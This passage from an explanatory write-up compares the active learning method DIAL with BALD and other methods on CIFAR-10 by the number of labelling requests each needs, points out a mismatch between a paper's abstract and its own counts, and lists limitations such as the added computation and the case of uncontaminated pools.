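| CIFAR-10 photographs, 62% | 1,556 | 1,636 | 1,700 | 1,844 | 1,828 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 66% | 3,076 | 4,020 | 3,636 | 4,468 | 3,956 |

DIAL needed up to 15% fewer requests than the next best method in the table. On CIFAR-10 it also chose fewer unfamiliar images than the others. (The abstract of Shayovitz and colleagues gives a saving of 35.1% on MNIST, but the counts behind it, 240 and 307, amount to 22%.)

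When the CIFAR-10 pool contained no unfamiliar images, DIAL did no better than random choice, although both beat the other methods after 2,100 requests. DIAL also takes more computation than BALD, so it makes most sense when the pool is contaminated and a sample of real test inputs is available. Its advantage may be smaller for large pretrained models, which these experiments did not include. *Beyond uncertainty in modern active learning for trustworthy AI*, a 2026 review, argues that pretraining changes a model's uncertainty and makes classical sample selection less meaningful.
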